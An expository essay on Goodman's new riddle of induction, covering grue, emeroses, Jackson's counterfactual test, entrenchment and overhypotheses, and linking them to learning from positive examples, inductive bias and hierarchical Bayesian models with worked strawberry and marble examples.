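# Goodman's new riddle of induction and what counts as the same kind as the training examples

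## The question of what counts as more of the same kind

The new riddle of induction, a problem in the philosophy of science, is how to tell which regularities in past observations give a reason to expect more of the same. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) set it out in its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He showed that the same observations support incompatible predictions, depending on the words used to describe them. The riddle arises for any person or machine that generalizes from a limited number of examples.

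### Fifty photographs of strawberries

Suppose a teacher takes fifty photographs before 1 June, each of a ripe strawberry on a white plate, and gives them to a learner. The teacher says only that the fifty belong to one kind, then shows the learner more photographs and asks whether each one belongs to the same kind.

Many descriptions fit all fifty pictures. Here are six, with the answer each implies for four new photographs. Every new photograph was taken before 1 June and shows a ripe strawberry on a white plate, except for the one change named at the head of its column.

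| Description of the kind | Blue plate | Unripe strawberry | Ripe raspberry | Taken after 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ripe strawberry | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ripe fruit | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Food on a white plate | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Photograph taken before 1 June | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ripe strawberry on a white plate, taken before 1 June | no | no | no | no |

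No two rows have the same set of answers. Another thousand pictures of ripe strawberries on white plates in May would not help the learner choose among the six descriptions, because all six fit those pictures too. Four yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, and for each set someone can construct a description that gives those answers and is true of all fifty photographs. For example, the description "one of the fifty, or the raspberry picture" is ugly, but it fits all fifty photographs and gives a yes for the raspberry and a no for the rest.

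A predicate is an expression, such as "is ripe" or "is on a white plate", that can be true or false of a thing. Its extension is the set of all the things it is true of. Predicates with different meanings can have the same extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives the example of "is a unicorn" and "is a centaur", which both have an empty extension. The six descriptions above have different extensions that overlap on the fifty photographs. The learner sees only a small part of each extension and has to guess the rest.

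A hypothesis is a claim that goes beyond the examined cases, such as "everything of this kind is a ripe strawberry". Induction from instances is the step from examined cases to such a claim. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, presents it as an argument with one premise for each case: emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on to emerald 1000, therefore all emeralds are green. The strawberry version has fifty premises. To project a predicate is to expect it to be true of unexamined cases as it was of the examined ones. A learner who expects the next member of the kind to be ripe projects "is ripe", and one who expects it to be on a white plate projects "is on a white plate".

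The two projections have the same logical form, so their form cannot show which is reasonable. Goodman illustrated this with another pair of inferences that share a form. Finding that a piece of copper conducts electricity gives some evidence that all copper does, but finding that a man in a room is a third son gives no evidence that the other men in the room are.

### Hume's question and Goodman's

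Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, describes two big problems about induction, an old one and a new one. The old one comes from David Hume, who asked why anyone should expect unexamined cases to resemble examined ones. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739), Hume argued that no reasoning can establish this resemblance. He held that a strict proof is impossible because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature without contradiction, and that any argument from experience is circular because it already assumes the resemblance. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), he wrote that bread has nourished people so far, but it does not follow that other bread that looks the same must do so too. He thought that custom, rather than argument, leads the mind from one case to the next.

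Hume came close to the newer question. He observed that nothing is as alike as eggs, yet no one expects all eggs to taste the same. He used the example to argue that people come to rely on a regularity only after a long run of trials, whereas a conclusion of pure reason would be as good after one trial as after a hundred. He did not ask which similarities between eggs a person may expect to find in the next one.

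The future resembles the past in some respects and differs from it in others, and Hume's account doesn't explain how people tell these respects apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates this with birthdays. Someone who has been under forty on every birthday so far has a perfect record of instances but no reason to expect to be under forty on the next one. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) distinguishes Goodman's problem from Hume's by what each thinker wanted justified. Goodman accepted that nobody can justify the belief that an inductive conclusion is true of the future. He wanted to know why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and reject others that the data support equally well. His most famous example of a rejected statement uses the invented predicate "grue", which is true of things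 examined before a time *t* if they are green, and of all other things if they are blue.

Granting Hume's principle of resemblance in full would not settle what counts as the same kind. A photograph taken in July cannot resemble the fifty training photographs in having been taken before 1 June. If the learner demands resemblance in every respect, no new picture qualifies, since a new picture is never one of the fifty. If resemblance in some respect is enough, everything qualifies, even a photograph of a bicycle, because it too is a photograph. The principle becomes usable only once somebody has said which respects count, which was the original question. Speaks remarks that assuming nature is uniform seems only to make Goodman's problem worse.

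Goodman thought that Hume's question, taken as a demand for an outside guarantee, needed no answer, since deduction has no such guarantee either. People accept rules of logic because the rules agree with the inferences they accept, and they correct particular inferences by the rules, until the two fit together. Goodman held that induction can be justified in the same way, and no better. A reader may well find this unsatisfying, since a community's accepted practice could be bad. But even a reader who agrees with Goodman still needs to know what the rules of induction are. The natural first attempt at a rule, "a generalization is confirmed by its instances", fails for the third sons and the birthdays.

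### Learning from members only

The strawberry learner is also handicapped because the teacher never shows it a picture that falls outside the kind. Computer scientists call this one-class learning, or learning from positive examples only. To sort new pictures, the learner needs a hypothesis with two halves, such as "everything of this kind is a ripe strawberry, and every ripe strawberry is of this kind". Positive examples can refute the first half. For example, adding a strawberry on a blue plate would rule out every description that requires a white plate. Positive examples can never refute the second half, because a counterexample would have to be a ripe strawberry that is *not* of the kind, which the teacher never shows. They can therefore show that a description is too narrow but not that it is too wide, so no number of them will rule out "is a photograph".

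Working systems deal with this by measuring similarity. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the system scores how similar a new item is to its representation of the target class and accepts the item if the score exceeds a threshold. This makes the task well defined, but the choice among the rows of the table now depends on the scoring function. If the score depends mostly on the background, the system will accept the raspberry on its white plate, whereas if it depends mostly on the fruit's shape, the system will accept the strawberry on the blue plate.

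The mathematical results on one-class learning offer little hope of doing without such choices. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) reviews what is provable when a learner must, with high probability, find a rule that makes few errors on new items. With no assumptions about how the positive examples arise, even halfspaces are unlearnable. A halfspace is about the simplest rule for items described by several measurements. It accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as every fruit whose weighted total of redness and size exceeds a cutoff. The earlier guarantees the paper surveys all depend either on strong assumptions about the distribution of the examples, such as that it is Gaussian (the bell curve), or on a very restricted set of rules. The paper seeks guarantees under weaker assumptions, but it still makes some.

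*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as the training data, amounts in its two-label form to learning from positive examples. It also connects learning from positive examples to Gold and Angluin's work on identifying a language from its sentences. The standard of success in that work is more lenient, because the number of examples the learner needs may depend on the language and on the order in which the sentences arrive.

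### What a learner brings to the examples

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it is allowed to consider. If the strawberry learner's class contains only "strawberry" and "ripe strawberry", the fifty photographs leave it uncertain only whether unripe strawberries count. If the class contains every possible way of sorting photographs, the learner can't tell how to classify any new photograph. The table lists only descriptions that come easily to an English speaker, but a machine's hypothesis class need not resemble them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that machine learning researchers now face questions similar to Goodman's, because image-recognition networks respond to features that people can't understand. For example, a network could fit the fifty strawberry photographs using a texture that nobody has a word for.

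Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples. It can come from having a small hypothesis class, trying the shortest description first, or choosing the most restrictive rule.

A learner without any bias does no better than chance. Suppose that all sixteen possible sets of answers for the four new photographs are equally likely to be right. Whatever the learner says about the raspberry, eight of the sixteen sets agree with it and eight disagree, and the same is true of the other three pictures. Every method of answering will therefore get half the answers wrong on average. This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert published in the 1990s. In the general version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses alongside Hume, any learning algorithm has an expected error of one half if all logically possible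 sequences of future events are equally likely.

Nobody believes all sixteen are equally likely, but the grounds for disbelieving it are not in the fifty photographs. Spreading belief evenly over the descriptions instead of the answers does not help either. If the six rows of the table get equal weight, the strawberry on the blue plate has a 4/6 probability of belonging to the kind. Adding a seventh row, "anything on a white plate", which gives the same four answers as "food on a white plate", lowers that probability to 4/7, although the learner has seen nothing new. Philosophers have long raised this objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that a person with no reason to favour any of several alternatives should give them equal probability. The alternatives can be divided up in more than one way, and the divisions give conflicting probabilities.

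The guarantees learning theory can offer are conditional. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 that a learning algorithm is better understood as a function of two inputs, the data and a model that somebody has chosen. Many algorithms provably perform well relative to the chosen model, but the proofs don't show which model to choose.

The question is whether examples alone can ever fix what counts as the same kind, or whether a learner must already prefer some predicates to others. If it must, the natural source of that preference is earlier experience, since most people who look at the photographs have seen plates before and know that the plate makes no difference to the fruit. Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober, John Norton and Samir Okasha, have drawn a similar lesson from Goodman. They hold that no single principle of uniformity lies behind all induction. Each inductive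 inference relies on its own factual assumption, which another induction supports by relying on a further assumption, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn think it leaves the sceptic's position as strong as before. The strawberry learner faces a practical version of this problem, because the earlier lessons about plates also consisted of examples, and something had to settle what those were examples of. Either the series of earlier lessons has no first member, or the learner has some preference that it did not get from examples. Such a preference might come with a language, an evolved nervous system or an engineer's design, or it might reflect real divisions in the world.

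## Emeralds that are green and grue

In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel tried to define when evidence confirms a generalization. He wanted the definition to depend only on the logical form of the sentences, as the definition of a valid deduction does, because he thought that without formal criteria people would have to rely on their feelings of conviction. His central rule was that instances confirm a generalization, so each green emerald supports "all emeralds are green". In the third chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman showed that following this rule without restriction leads to contradictory predictions. Hempel later conceded that the argument defeated his definition.

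### One set of emeralds, two predictions

For Goodman, evidence confirms a generalization only if it makes the unexamined cases more credible, as his piece of copper does for other copper. Establishing part of a claim is not enough. Suppose a sentence joins unrelated claims about a prime number, the far side of the Moon and the weekday of Elizabeth I's coronation. Someone who establishes the claim about the number has less of the sentence left to prove, but knows no more about the Moon.

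The argument assumes that a chosen time *t* is still in the future and that every emerald examined so far is green.

1. Each examined emerald is an instance of "all emeralds are green", so by the rule each one confirms that hypothesis.
2. Each of these emeralds is also grue, because it is green and somebody examined it before *t*.
3. Each examined emerald is therefore an instance of "all emeralds are grue" as well, and by the same rule it confirms that hypothesis equally well.
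4. An emerald that nobody examines until after *t* is grue only if it is blue.
5. The same observations therefore support two predictions about the next emerald to turn up after *t*: that it will be green and that it will be blue.

Goodman expected emeralds examined after *t* to be green, and he assumed his readers did too. He objected that the rule gives no reason to prefer that prediction. As with the strawberry photographs, more examples of the same sort don't help, because both hypotheses fit every green emerald examined before *t*.

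Nothing has to change colour to be grue on Goodman's definition, though people often misread "grue" as the name of a colour that changes. An emerald that a jeweller inspected in 1950 and found to be green is grue, and it will still be green and grue after *t*. If all emeralds were grue, those that nobody had examined by *t* would be blue, and they could have been blue for as long as they had existed. The choice of *t* does not matter. In the 1946 article where he first raised the problem, Goodman used V-E Day, the end of the Second World War in Europe, and imagined a bowl from which someone had drawn a red marble on each of the ninety-nine days up to it.

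Goodman also introduced a partner for "grue". "Bleen" is true of things examined before *t* if they are blue, and of all other things if they are green. The four words sort green and blue things like this:

| | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | green and grue | green and bleen |
| Blue thing | blue and bleen | blue and grue |

All the evidence available before *t* comes from the left-hand column, where "green" and "grue" are true of the same things. The predictions concern the right-hand column, where they are true of different things.

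### Why anything confirms anything

Goodman's trick works for every prediction, so his conclusion is much more damaging than a single bad prediction, which a small repair to the rule might have fixed. If we replace "blue" in the definition of "grue" with "red", "transparent" or "worthless", the examined emeralds will confirm that all the others are red, transparent or worthless.

The rule also supports predictions about things other than emeralds. In a footnote, Goodman defined "emerose" to apply to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is an emerald, and all of them are grue. By the rule, these emeralds confirm that all emeroses are grue, which implies that roses examined after *t* will be blue.

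The two tricks can be combined into a general method. Suppose that all the examined As are B, and that someone wants to predict that the Cs examined later will be D. Let K be the kind whose members are the As examined before *t* and the Cs examined later. Let Q be true of things examined before *t* if they are B, and of other things if they are D. Every K examined so far is Q. If instances always confirm, the evidence supports "all Ks are Q", which implies that the later Cs will be D. For example, black ravens would support the prediction that next year's swans will be purple. Because the same method works for any prediction, the rule that instances always confirm gives no guidance about which one to make. Goodman called this result, that "anything confirms anything", intolerable.

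### Changing the kind instead of the colour

"Grue" distorts the property that people ascribe to emeralds, while "emerose" distorts the kind of thing that has the property. Goodman remarked that philosophers had hardly noticed the problem with kinds and that it was no easier to solve than the problem with properties. The problem with kinds is also closer to the task of a learner who must decide whether a new item belongs with the examples.

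Two people who disagree about whether emeralds are green or grue still agree about which stones are emeralds. When a new emerald turns up after *t*, they can look at it and find out who was right. Suppose instead that a teacher shows two learners a tray of emeralds before *t*, says that they all belong to one kind, and after *t* holds up a rose. A learner who took the kind to be emeralds says that the rose does not belong, and a learner who took it to be emeroses says that it does. Both can see that it is a rose and may agree about its colour, its scent and the date, so examining it more closely won't settle their disagreement about where the kind ends.

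The strawberry learner is in this position. The description "strawberries photographed before 1 June and raspberries photographed later" fits all fifty photographs. Under that description, a raspberry photographed in July belongs to the kind and a strawberry photographed then does not. The teacher asked whether the next photograph belongs to the kind, whereas asking what colour the next strawberry will be assumes the kind is already settled.

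### Attempts to ban the predicate

At first, most people think something must be wrong with the word "grue". Philosophers have proposed several explanations of what is wrong with it.

The definition of "grue" mentions a particular time, so one proposal is to exclude hypotheses that refer to particular times, places or objects. This would also exclude the hypothesis about the third sons in a particular room. Goodman replied that "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green", which refers to a particular place. Excluding every hypothesis that has such an equivalent would exclude all hypotheses. The ban could instead be limited to hypotheses that nobody can express without naming a particular time or place, but it would then exclude none, since anyone can coin a single word for "man in this room", just as "grue" is a single word.

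A supporter of the ban can answer that the meaning of "grue" involves a time, however short the word is. Rudolf Carnap, who was building a formal logic of induction, took this line in his 1947 reply to Goodman. He called a property purely qualitative if we can express it without naming any individual thing or position, as with "blue or not warm". He called it purely positional if it consists only in being a certain individual or position, and mixed if it combines the two. Carnap tentatively suggested that all purely qualitative properties are projectible and that no purely positional ones are. The mixed ones, which include grue, needed further study.

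Goodman's answer is the best-known step in the debate. He pointed out that the definitions work in both directions:

- A thing is grue if somebody examined it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if somebody examined it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody did and it is green.
- A thing is green if somebody examined it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody did and it is bleen.
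- A thing is blue if somebody examined it before *t* and it is bleen, or if nobody did and it is grue.

In the table of the four words, green things are grue in the left-hand column and bleen in the right-hand one, which matches the last two definitions. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to explain what English speakers mean by "green", and could object that "green" is the positional word. Goodman concluded that whether a predicate is qualitative depends on the vocabulary a speaker starts from.

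A ban on positional predicates would also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which is positional but appears in good cosmological hypotheses.

Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argued that the symmetry between the two vocabularies weakens Goodman's case. To make the symmetry perfect, a grue speaker would have to translate the rest of science too, including the wavelengths of light and the chemistry of emeralds. The two descriptions may then be two notations for the same facts, which leaves a theory of induction nothing to choose between. If the symmetry is imperfect, some fact separates the two descriptions, and a theory of induction can use it. This is a good reply to the claim that no account of induction could ever tell green from grue. It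 doesn't rescue the bare rule that instances confirm, because that rule makes no use of wavelengths or chemistry, so a learner who has only examples and the rule still has no basis for preferring green.

"Grue" also looks suspicious because its definition contains an "or" that seems to join two unrelated properties. In his foreword to a later edition of Goodman's book, the philosopher Hilary Putnam answered that a predicate is disjunctive only relative to a choice of basic predicates. If the basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" contains the "or". Even within English, it is hard to reject predicates for being disjunctive, because every predicate has a disjunctive equivalent. For example, a thing is green exactly when it is either green and heavy or green and not heavy. Some predicates with natural disjunctive definitions, such as "parent" (mother or father),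 also support good predictions.

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, proposed that induction should start from predicates that people can learn from examples that someone points out. A child can learn "green" by looking at leaves and frogs, but someone checking whether a newly found stone is grue seems to need to know the date as well as look at the stone. Richard Swinburne similarly distinguished predicates that people can apply without knowing when or where a thing is from predicates that require this knowledge.

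Putnam answered that someone could build an instrument that detects grue. For example, a box with a colour sensor and a clock inside could light a lamp for green stones before *t* and for blue ones from *t* onwards. A person who puts a newly found stone in the box can see whether it is grue without knowing the date, and could teach the word to others by pointing at the lamp.

An ordinary colour meter needs no clock, but in the grue vocabulary it is the device that switches, since it responds to grue stones before *t* and to bleen ones afterwards. To explain how it switches without a clock, the grue speaker would also have to redescribe its wiring, which leads to the wholesale translation of science that Norton considers. Salmon's proposal also has a simpler weakness, which does not depend on any instrument. Every green thing a teacher can point to before *t* is also grue, so pointing cannot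 show the child whether the teacher means green or grue.

Carnap's inductive logic assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, and those probabilities depended on which predicates the language treated as basic. Putnam's foreword gives an example of how much this matters. Suppose we know only that a length *L* lies between 0 and 1. How probable is it that *L* lies between 0 and 1/2?

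If length is the basic magnitude, it seems fair to spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths. The interval from 0 to 1/2 is half of the range, so the answer is 0.5. If the basic magnitude is instead the square of the length, *L*² also lies between 0 and 1, and *L* is at most 1/2 exactly when *L*² is at most 1/4. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible values of *L*² therefore gives 0.25. The two answers differ even though the question and the information are the same.

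Both *L* and *L*² are natural quantities to spread belief over, since the size of a square tile can mean its side or its area. If the probability is instead even over *L*ⁿ, the probability that *L* is at most 1/2 is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.125 for the cube and about 0.71 for the square root. By choosing *n*, a person can get any answer strictly between 0 and 1.

Carnap's solution was to treat some magnitudes, such as length, as fundamental. That gives a definite answer, but the arithmetic gives no reason to choose length over its square. The tile example is a continuous version of the problem with the six descriptions of the strawberries, where adding a seventh description changed the probabilities. It is milder than the emerald riddle in one respect, because if someone measured a few hundred tiles from the same factory, the measurements would soon outweigh the starting assumption, and people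 who started with sides would come to agree with people who started with areas about the next tile. Examining more emeralds before *t* would never settle the disagreement between the green and grue hypotheses.

None of these bans separates "green" from "grue" without relying on the speaker's starting vocabulary. Michael Titelbaum later proved a general result about evidence and changes of language that covers many such attempts. Goodman distinguished the two predicates by how often people had actually projected each one, which he called its entrenchment, rather than by anything in the words or their definitions.

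### Jackson's question about unexamined emeralds

In his 1975 article "Grue", the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson rejected the search for bad predicates. He argued that all consistent predicates are projectible, and that the riddle arises when people forget a condition they already apply to ordinary inferences.

Suppose a diner has seen many lobsters, all of them red. The diner should not conclude that lobsters in the sea are red, because those lobsters had all been boiled and would not have been red otherwise. Jackson's condition generalizes this. Suppose all the Fs in the evidence are G and also have some further feature H. If we know that these Fs would not have been G without H, the evidence does not support the claim that Fs without H are G. In the diner's case, F is "lobster", H is "boiled" and G is "red".

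For the emeralds, H is "examined". Suppose somebody has examined an emerald and found it to be green. It would still have been green if nobody had examined it, since looking at a stone does not change its colour, so the projection of "green" passes the test. But a green stone that nobody has examined is bleen, so the unexamined emerald would not have been grue. Its being grue is therefore no reason to expect other emeralds to be grue. Jackson gets this result without a list of approved words.

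Jackson added that "grue" would pass the test in a different world. Suppose that emeralds were naturally blue and that the light people use to examine them turned them green at once. An examined emerald in that world would have been blue if nobody had looked at it, so it would have been grue either way. He thought that people there should believe that unexamined emeralds are grue.

The example helps him less than it first appears to. The next emerald anyone there looks at will also turn green, so the grue hypothesis is right only about the stones still in the ground. And the people of that world would have reached it by discovering how the crystal reacts to light and generalizing that to all emeralds, not by counting grue emeralds. They would have worked out the colours from there and used "grue" only to describe the result.

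Jackson's condition connects the riddle to ordinary statistical practice. Researchers worry that how they collected or measured a sample produced their result, and on Jackson's view "grue" is an extreme case, in which the result depends on the sampling because of how the word is defined. The condition also gives the strawberry learner a reason not to treat the white plate as a mark of the kind, since the strawberries would not have been on white plates if the teacher had not set out to photograph them.

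The condition helps much less with the other descriptions. Each of the fifty would have been both a strawberry and a fruit even if nobody had photographed it, so the condition gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

Emeroses raise a similar problem. All the emeroses examined before *t* are green emeralds, and each would have been green even if nobody had examined it. Jackson's condition therefore does not block the inference that all emeroses are green, which implies that the roses examined later will be green. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter strengthened the condition to require a reasonable belief that the things in the evidence would still have been Fs as well as G. An emerald that nobody had examined before *t* would not have been an emerose, so the strengthened condition blocks the inference.

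Peter Godfrey-Smith found a way around that too, using a class that contains all emeralds, examined or not, and every rose that nobody has examined. An examined emerald would have belonged to this class and been green even if nobody had examined it, so the evidence passes the strengthened test and supports the absurd prediction that the unexamined roses are green. A statistician would object that the sample came from only one part of the class. That is a good objection for someone who already knows what the class contains, but the learner with the tray of emeralds is still trying to find that out. They cannot tell whether the tray is a fair sample of the kind or a sample of only one part of it.

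Israel Scheffler used a list to construct a predicate that the test does not rule out. If the examined emeralds are named *e*₁ to *e*₉₉₉, the predicate is true of those 999 stones if they are green and of everything else if it is blue. If nobody had examined *e*₁, it would still have been *e*₁ and still have been green, so the predicate would still have been true of it. The description "one of the fifty, or the raspberry picture" also fits its examples by listing them.

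### Mirror-image answers

Jackson asks what would have happened if nobody had examined a certain green emerald. The main objection to him is that a supporter of "grue" can say it would have been blue, and therefore still grue. On that answer, "green" fails the test instead of "grue". *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) distinguishes two versions of this objection and replies to both.

Adina Roskies's 2008 version is about knowledge. Jackson's condition applies only if we *know* that the emerald would not have been grue if nobody had examined it. To know that, we seem to need to know what colour unexamined emeralds are, which is what the induction was supposed to tell us.

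Warren replies that the knowledge comes from a general theory of the physical world, which people reached by long observation and by looking for the best explanation. The theory implies that looking at a stone does not determine its colour, and people may rely on it when they judge a newly invented predicate. Someone who denies the theory disagrees about how the world works, not just about which words to use. A person who speaks of grue and bleen but accepts the same physics would say that the emerald would have been bleen if no one had examined it, and so would agree with Jackson. Warren also reports that Jackson told the philosopher Douglas Stalker that a full defence of his approach would take a very long book.

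Christopher Dorst pressed the other version, which concerns what makes a claim about an unreal situation true. On the standard account, "if nobody had examined this emerald, it would have been green" is true if, among the possible situations in which nobody examined the emerald, it is green in those most similar to the actual one. Dorst pointed out that a grue speaker, who thinks that grue things look alike, might count a situation in which the unexamined emerald is blue as more similar to ours than one in which it is green. Jackson's answer would then depend on a standard of similarity that the grue speaker does not share.

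Warren thinks that a person who used "similar" in this way would no longer mean by it what other people mean. He adds that if *t* is the start of 2020, the grue speaker will conclude that an emerald first examined after that date is blue, then look at it and see that it is green. Moving the date to 2021 or 2022 would only delay the disappointment by a year or two.

This is a good reply to the opponent Warren has in mind, who accepts the ordinary view of every physical fact, including the colours of emeralds, and disputes only what counts as similar. It would have been less useful in 2019 against someone who really expected blue emeralds. Nobody could yet point to a failed prediction for 2020, and arguing from the failure of predictions for earlier dates would have been another induction, one that projects "fails when its date arrives".

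The argument against that person has to rest on the appeal to general theory. Warren holds that this appeal is not circular, because the reasons for accepting the theory are explanatory and do not include the inference about emeralds. But people built the theory by projecting predicates such as "green" and "conducts electricity", and they never seriously considered the grue-like alternatives as explanations. Someone can then ask why explanations in the familiar terms are better, which is Goodman's question applied to explanations.

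## Bags of marbles and the record of past predictions

The theories people use to defend "green" against "grue" grew out of earlier predictions that used "green" and words like it. In the fourth chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman used that history to answer the riddle. He proposed that people are justified in projecting "green" rather than "grue" because they have projected "green" far more often.

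### Goodman's rule

A person actually projects a hypothesis when they adopt it after checking some of its instances, with no counterexample found and some cases still unexamined. A hypothesis that the evidence allowed but nobody adopted was not actually projected. A jeweller who concluded in 1950 that the next emerald would be green actually projected "green". She could have projected "grue" on the same evidence, but neither she nor anyone else in the trade did.

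People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" has what Goodman called the "more impressive biography". In his terminology, it is much better entrenched than "grue".

Two hypotheses conflict if they make incompatible predictions about some case. If one of them uses a much better entrenched predicate, and no hypothesis with a still better record conflicts with it, then it overrides the other. The rule works like this for the emeralds:

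1. Before *t*, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both have many positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases left to examine.
2. They conflict about every emerald that nobody examines before *t*.
3. Both hypotheses are about emeralds, so the comparison depends on "green" and "grue".
4. "Green" is much better entrenched, so "all emeralds are green" overrides its rival.

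The rule also covers changes to the kind of object. Suppose that every rose examined so far is red. "All roses are red" then conflicts with "all emeroses are green" about the roses examined after *t*. "Red" and "green" have similar records, but people have made many predictions about roses and none about emeroses, so the rule selects the hypothesis about roses.

Goodman's rule helps the strawberry learner less. It gives a reason to reject "strawberries photographed before 1 June and raspberries photographed later", but no reason to prefer "strawberry" to "fruit", since both have long records. When two well-entrenched hypotheses conflict, neither overrides the other under the rule, and people normally decide between them by examining a case where their predictions differ. A learner who is shown only strawberries never sees such a case, and so cannot find out from the examples that "fruit"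 is too wide.

### Old records and new words

Goodman attached entrenchment to a predicate's extension, the set of things it applies to, because otherwise the French word "vert" would have a different record from "green", and a newly coined synonym would have no record at all. A predicate gains entrenchment whenever someone projects it or any other predicate with the same extension, so "vert" and "green" share one record. Renaming "grue" would not entrench it. If everyone agreed tomorrow to use the word "green" for grue things, the word would lose its record because its extension would have changed.

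This arrangement has a drawback, because an extension includes unexamined cases. People can learn from a dictionary that "vert" and "green" apply to the same things, but they need an induction to establish that every animal with a heart also has kidneys. Until they accept that induction, they cannot credit "has kidneys" with the record of "has a heart".

A rule that always favoured old predicates would also prevent scientists from adopting new ones. Nobody had made predictions with the word "radioactive" when Marie and Pierre Curie introduced it in 1898. Goodman's rule does not exclude a predicate merely for being new, since it rejects a hypothesis only when a better-entrenched rival fits the same evidence. No established hypothesis that fitted the first tests on thorium predicted that the next sample would be inactive.

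Still, someone in 1898 could have invented a rival to "radioactive", such as "radioactive if examined before *t*, and otherwise magnetic". Neither predicate had a record then, so comparing their records would not have favored either one. Goodman needed a way for a new predicate to gain credit before anyone had used it much.

### One red marble

Goodman's solution uses a stack of bags of marbles. Suppose someone empties several bags and finds that some held only black marbles and the others only white ones. They then draw a single red marble from a new bag. They have never seen a red marble from this stack before, but they can reasonably expect the rest of the bag to be red, because every bag they emptied held marbles of only one colour.

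Goodman called "every bag in the stack is uniform in colour" an overhypothesis of "all the marbles in this bag are red". He defined overhypotheses using parent predicates. A parent predicate applies to classes of things, including the class of everything the original predicate applies to. "Uniform in colour" is a parent of "red" because the class of red things is uniform in colour. "Bagful from this stack" is a parent of "marble in this bag". Replacing both predicates in the hypothesis with their parents gives the overhypothesis.

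The black and white bags support the overhypothesis although they contain no red marbles, and the overhypothesis supports the prediction about red. Similar reasoning could support projecting "radioactive". By 1898 chemists had repeatedly found that pure samples of an element share a melting point, a density and a spectrum. Those findings supported the overhypothesis that samples of an element behave alike, which gave people a reason to project "radioactive" from a few samples of thorium to the rest. The invented rival has no parent predicate with a comparable record of past predictions.

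Goodman saw that people can contrive overhypotheses too. He coined "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to the one bag of marbles under study. If the ships in each fleet are all painted one colour, many fleets support "every bagleet is uniform in colour", but the colours of ships are not evidence about the colours of marbles. He excluded this overhypothesis because "bagleet" is much less entrenched than "bagful". The marble example therefore extends the theory of entrenchment without replacing it, since the choice among overhypotheses also depends on the record of past predictions.

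### An accident of history

Goodman argued that earlier solutions to the riddle failed. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, an article in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, argued that his own solution was also inadequate.

A common objection is that Goodman makes the validity of an inference an accident of history. Imagine a community that has projected "grue" for centuries and never "green". Under Goodman's rule, its members should expect blue emeralds after *t*, just as English speakers should expect green ones. Goodman accepted this. He held that predicates become the right ones to project by becoming entrenched, so it is no coincidence that the entrenched predicates are the right ones.

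That answer explains which inferences count as valid, but not why the entrenched predicates have worked so well. A predicate can be projected for a long time without much success. Astrologers have projected "born under Leo" for some two thousand years, and Goodman's measure counts those projections like any others. Counterexamples eliminate particular astrological hypotheses, but the predicate stays entrenched, and this can count in favor of the next untested hypothesis that uses it.

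A defender could add that "green" has a long record because predictions using it have succeeded. If someone in 1900 had projected a version of "grue" with 1950 as its date, their predictions would have been false from 1950 onwards, and people tend to drop predicates that lead to false predictions. This makes the record look less accidental, but using it against a version whose date is still to come requires another induction.

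Goodman replied, as he did to Hume's question, that nobody has any guarantees. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, which no rival theory supplies either. But a critic could ask only for some difference between "green" and "grue" besides people's past preference for "green". Entrenchment can't provide one, because it consists only of that preference.

### Learning that bags are uniform

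Psychologists took up overhypotheses for a different purpose, to explain how children learn so much from so few examples. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, described a statistical learner that works out the contents of individual bags and the general character of the stack at the same time. Its knowledge has three levels:

- The lowest level is the mix of colours in each bag.
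- The middle level consists of two quantities. One, α, is low if each bag tends to hold a single colour and high if each bag resembles the stack as a whole. The other, β, is the share of each colour across the stack.
- The top level is a set of initial expectations about α and β, which the modellers choose.

Suppose the learner draws one black marble from a new bag. If β is the share of black marbles in the stack, the probability that the next marble from that bag is also black is

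(1 + αβ) / (1 + α).

A simplified version shows how experience with other bags changes this number. Half the marbles in the stack are black and half are white, so β = 0.5. The value of α is either 0.1 or 10, and the learner initially considers the two equally likely. If α = 0.1, the formula gives 1.05/1.1, or about 0.955. If α = 10, it gives 6/11, or about 0.545.

The learner now draws two marbles from each of several other bags, and each pair matches. A matching pair is 0.955/0.545 = 1.75 times as likely if α is 0.1 as if α is 10, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of uniform bags by 1.75. After five bags the odds are about 16 to 1.

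| Other bags sampled, all with matching pairs | Probability that α = 0.1 | Probability that the next marble from the new bag is black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.95 |

In every row, the evidence from the new bag is one black marble. The learner predicts more confidently only because it has found out what the other bags are like.

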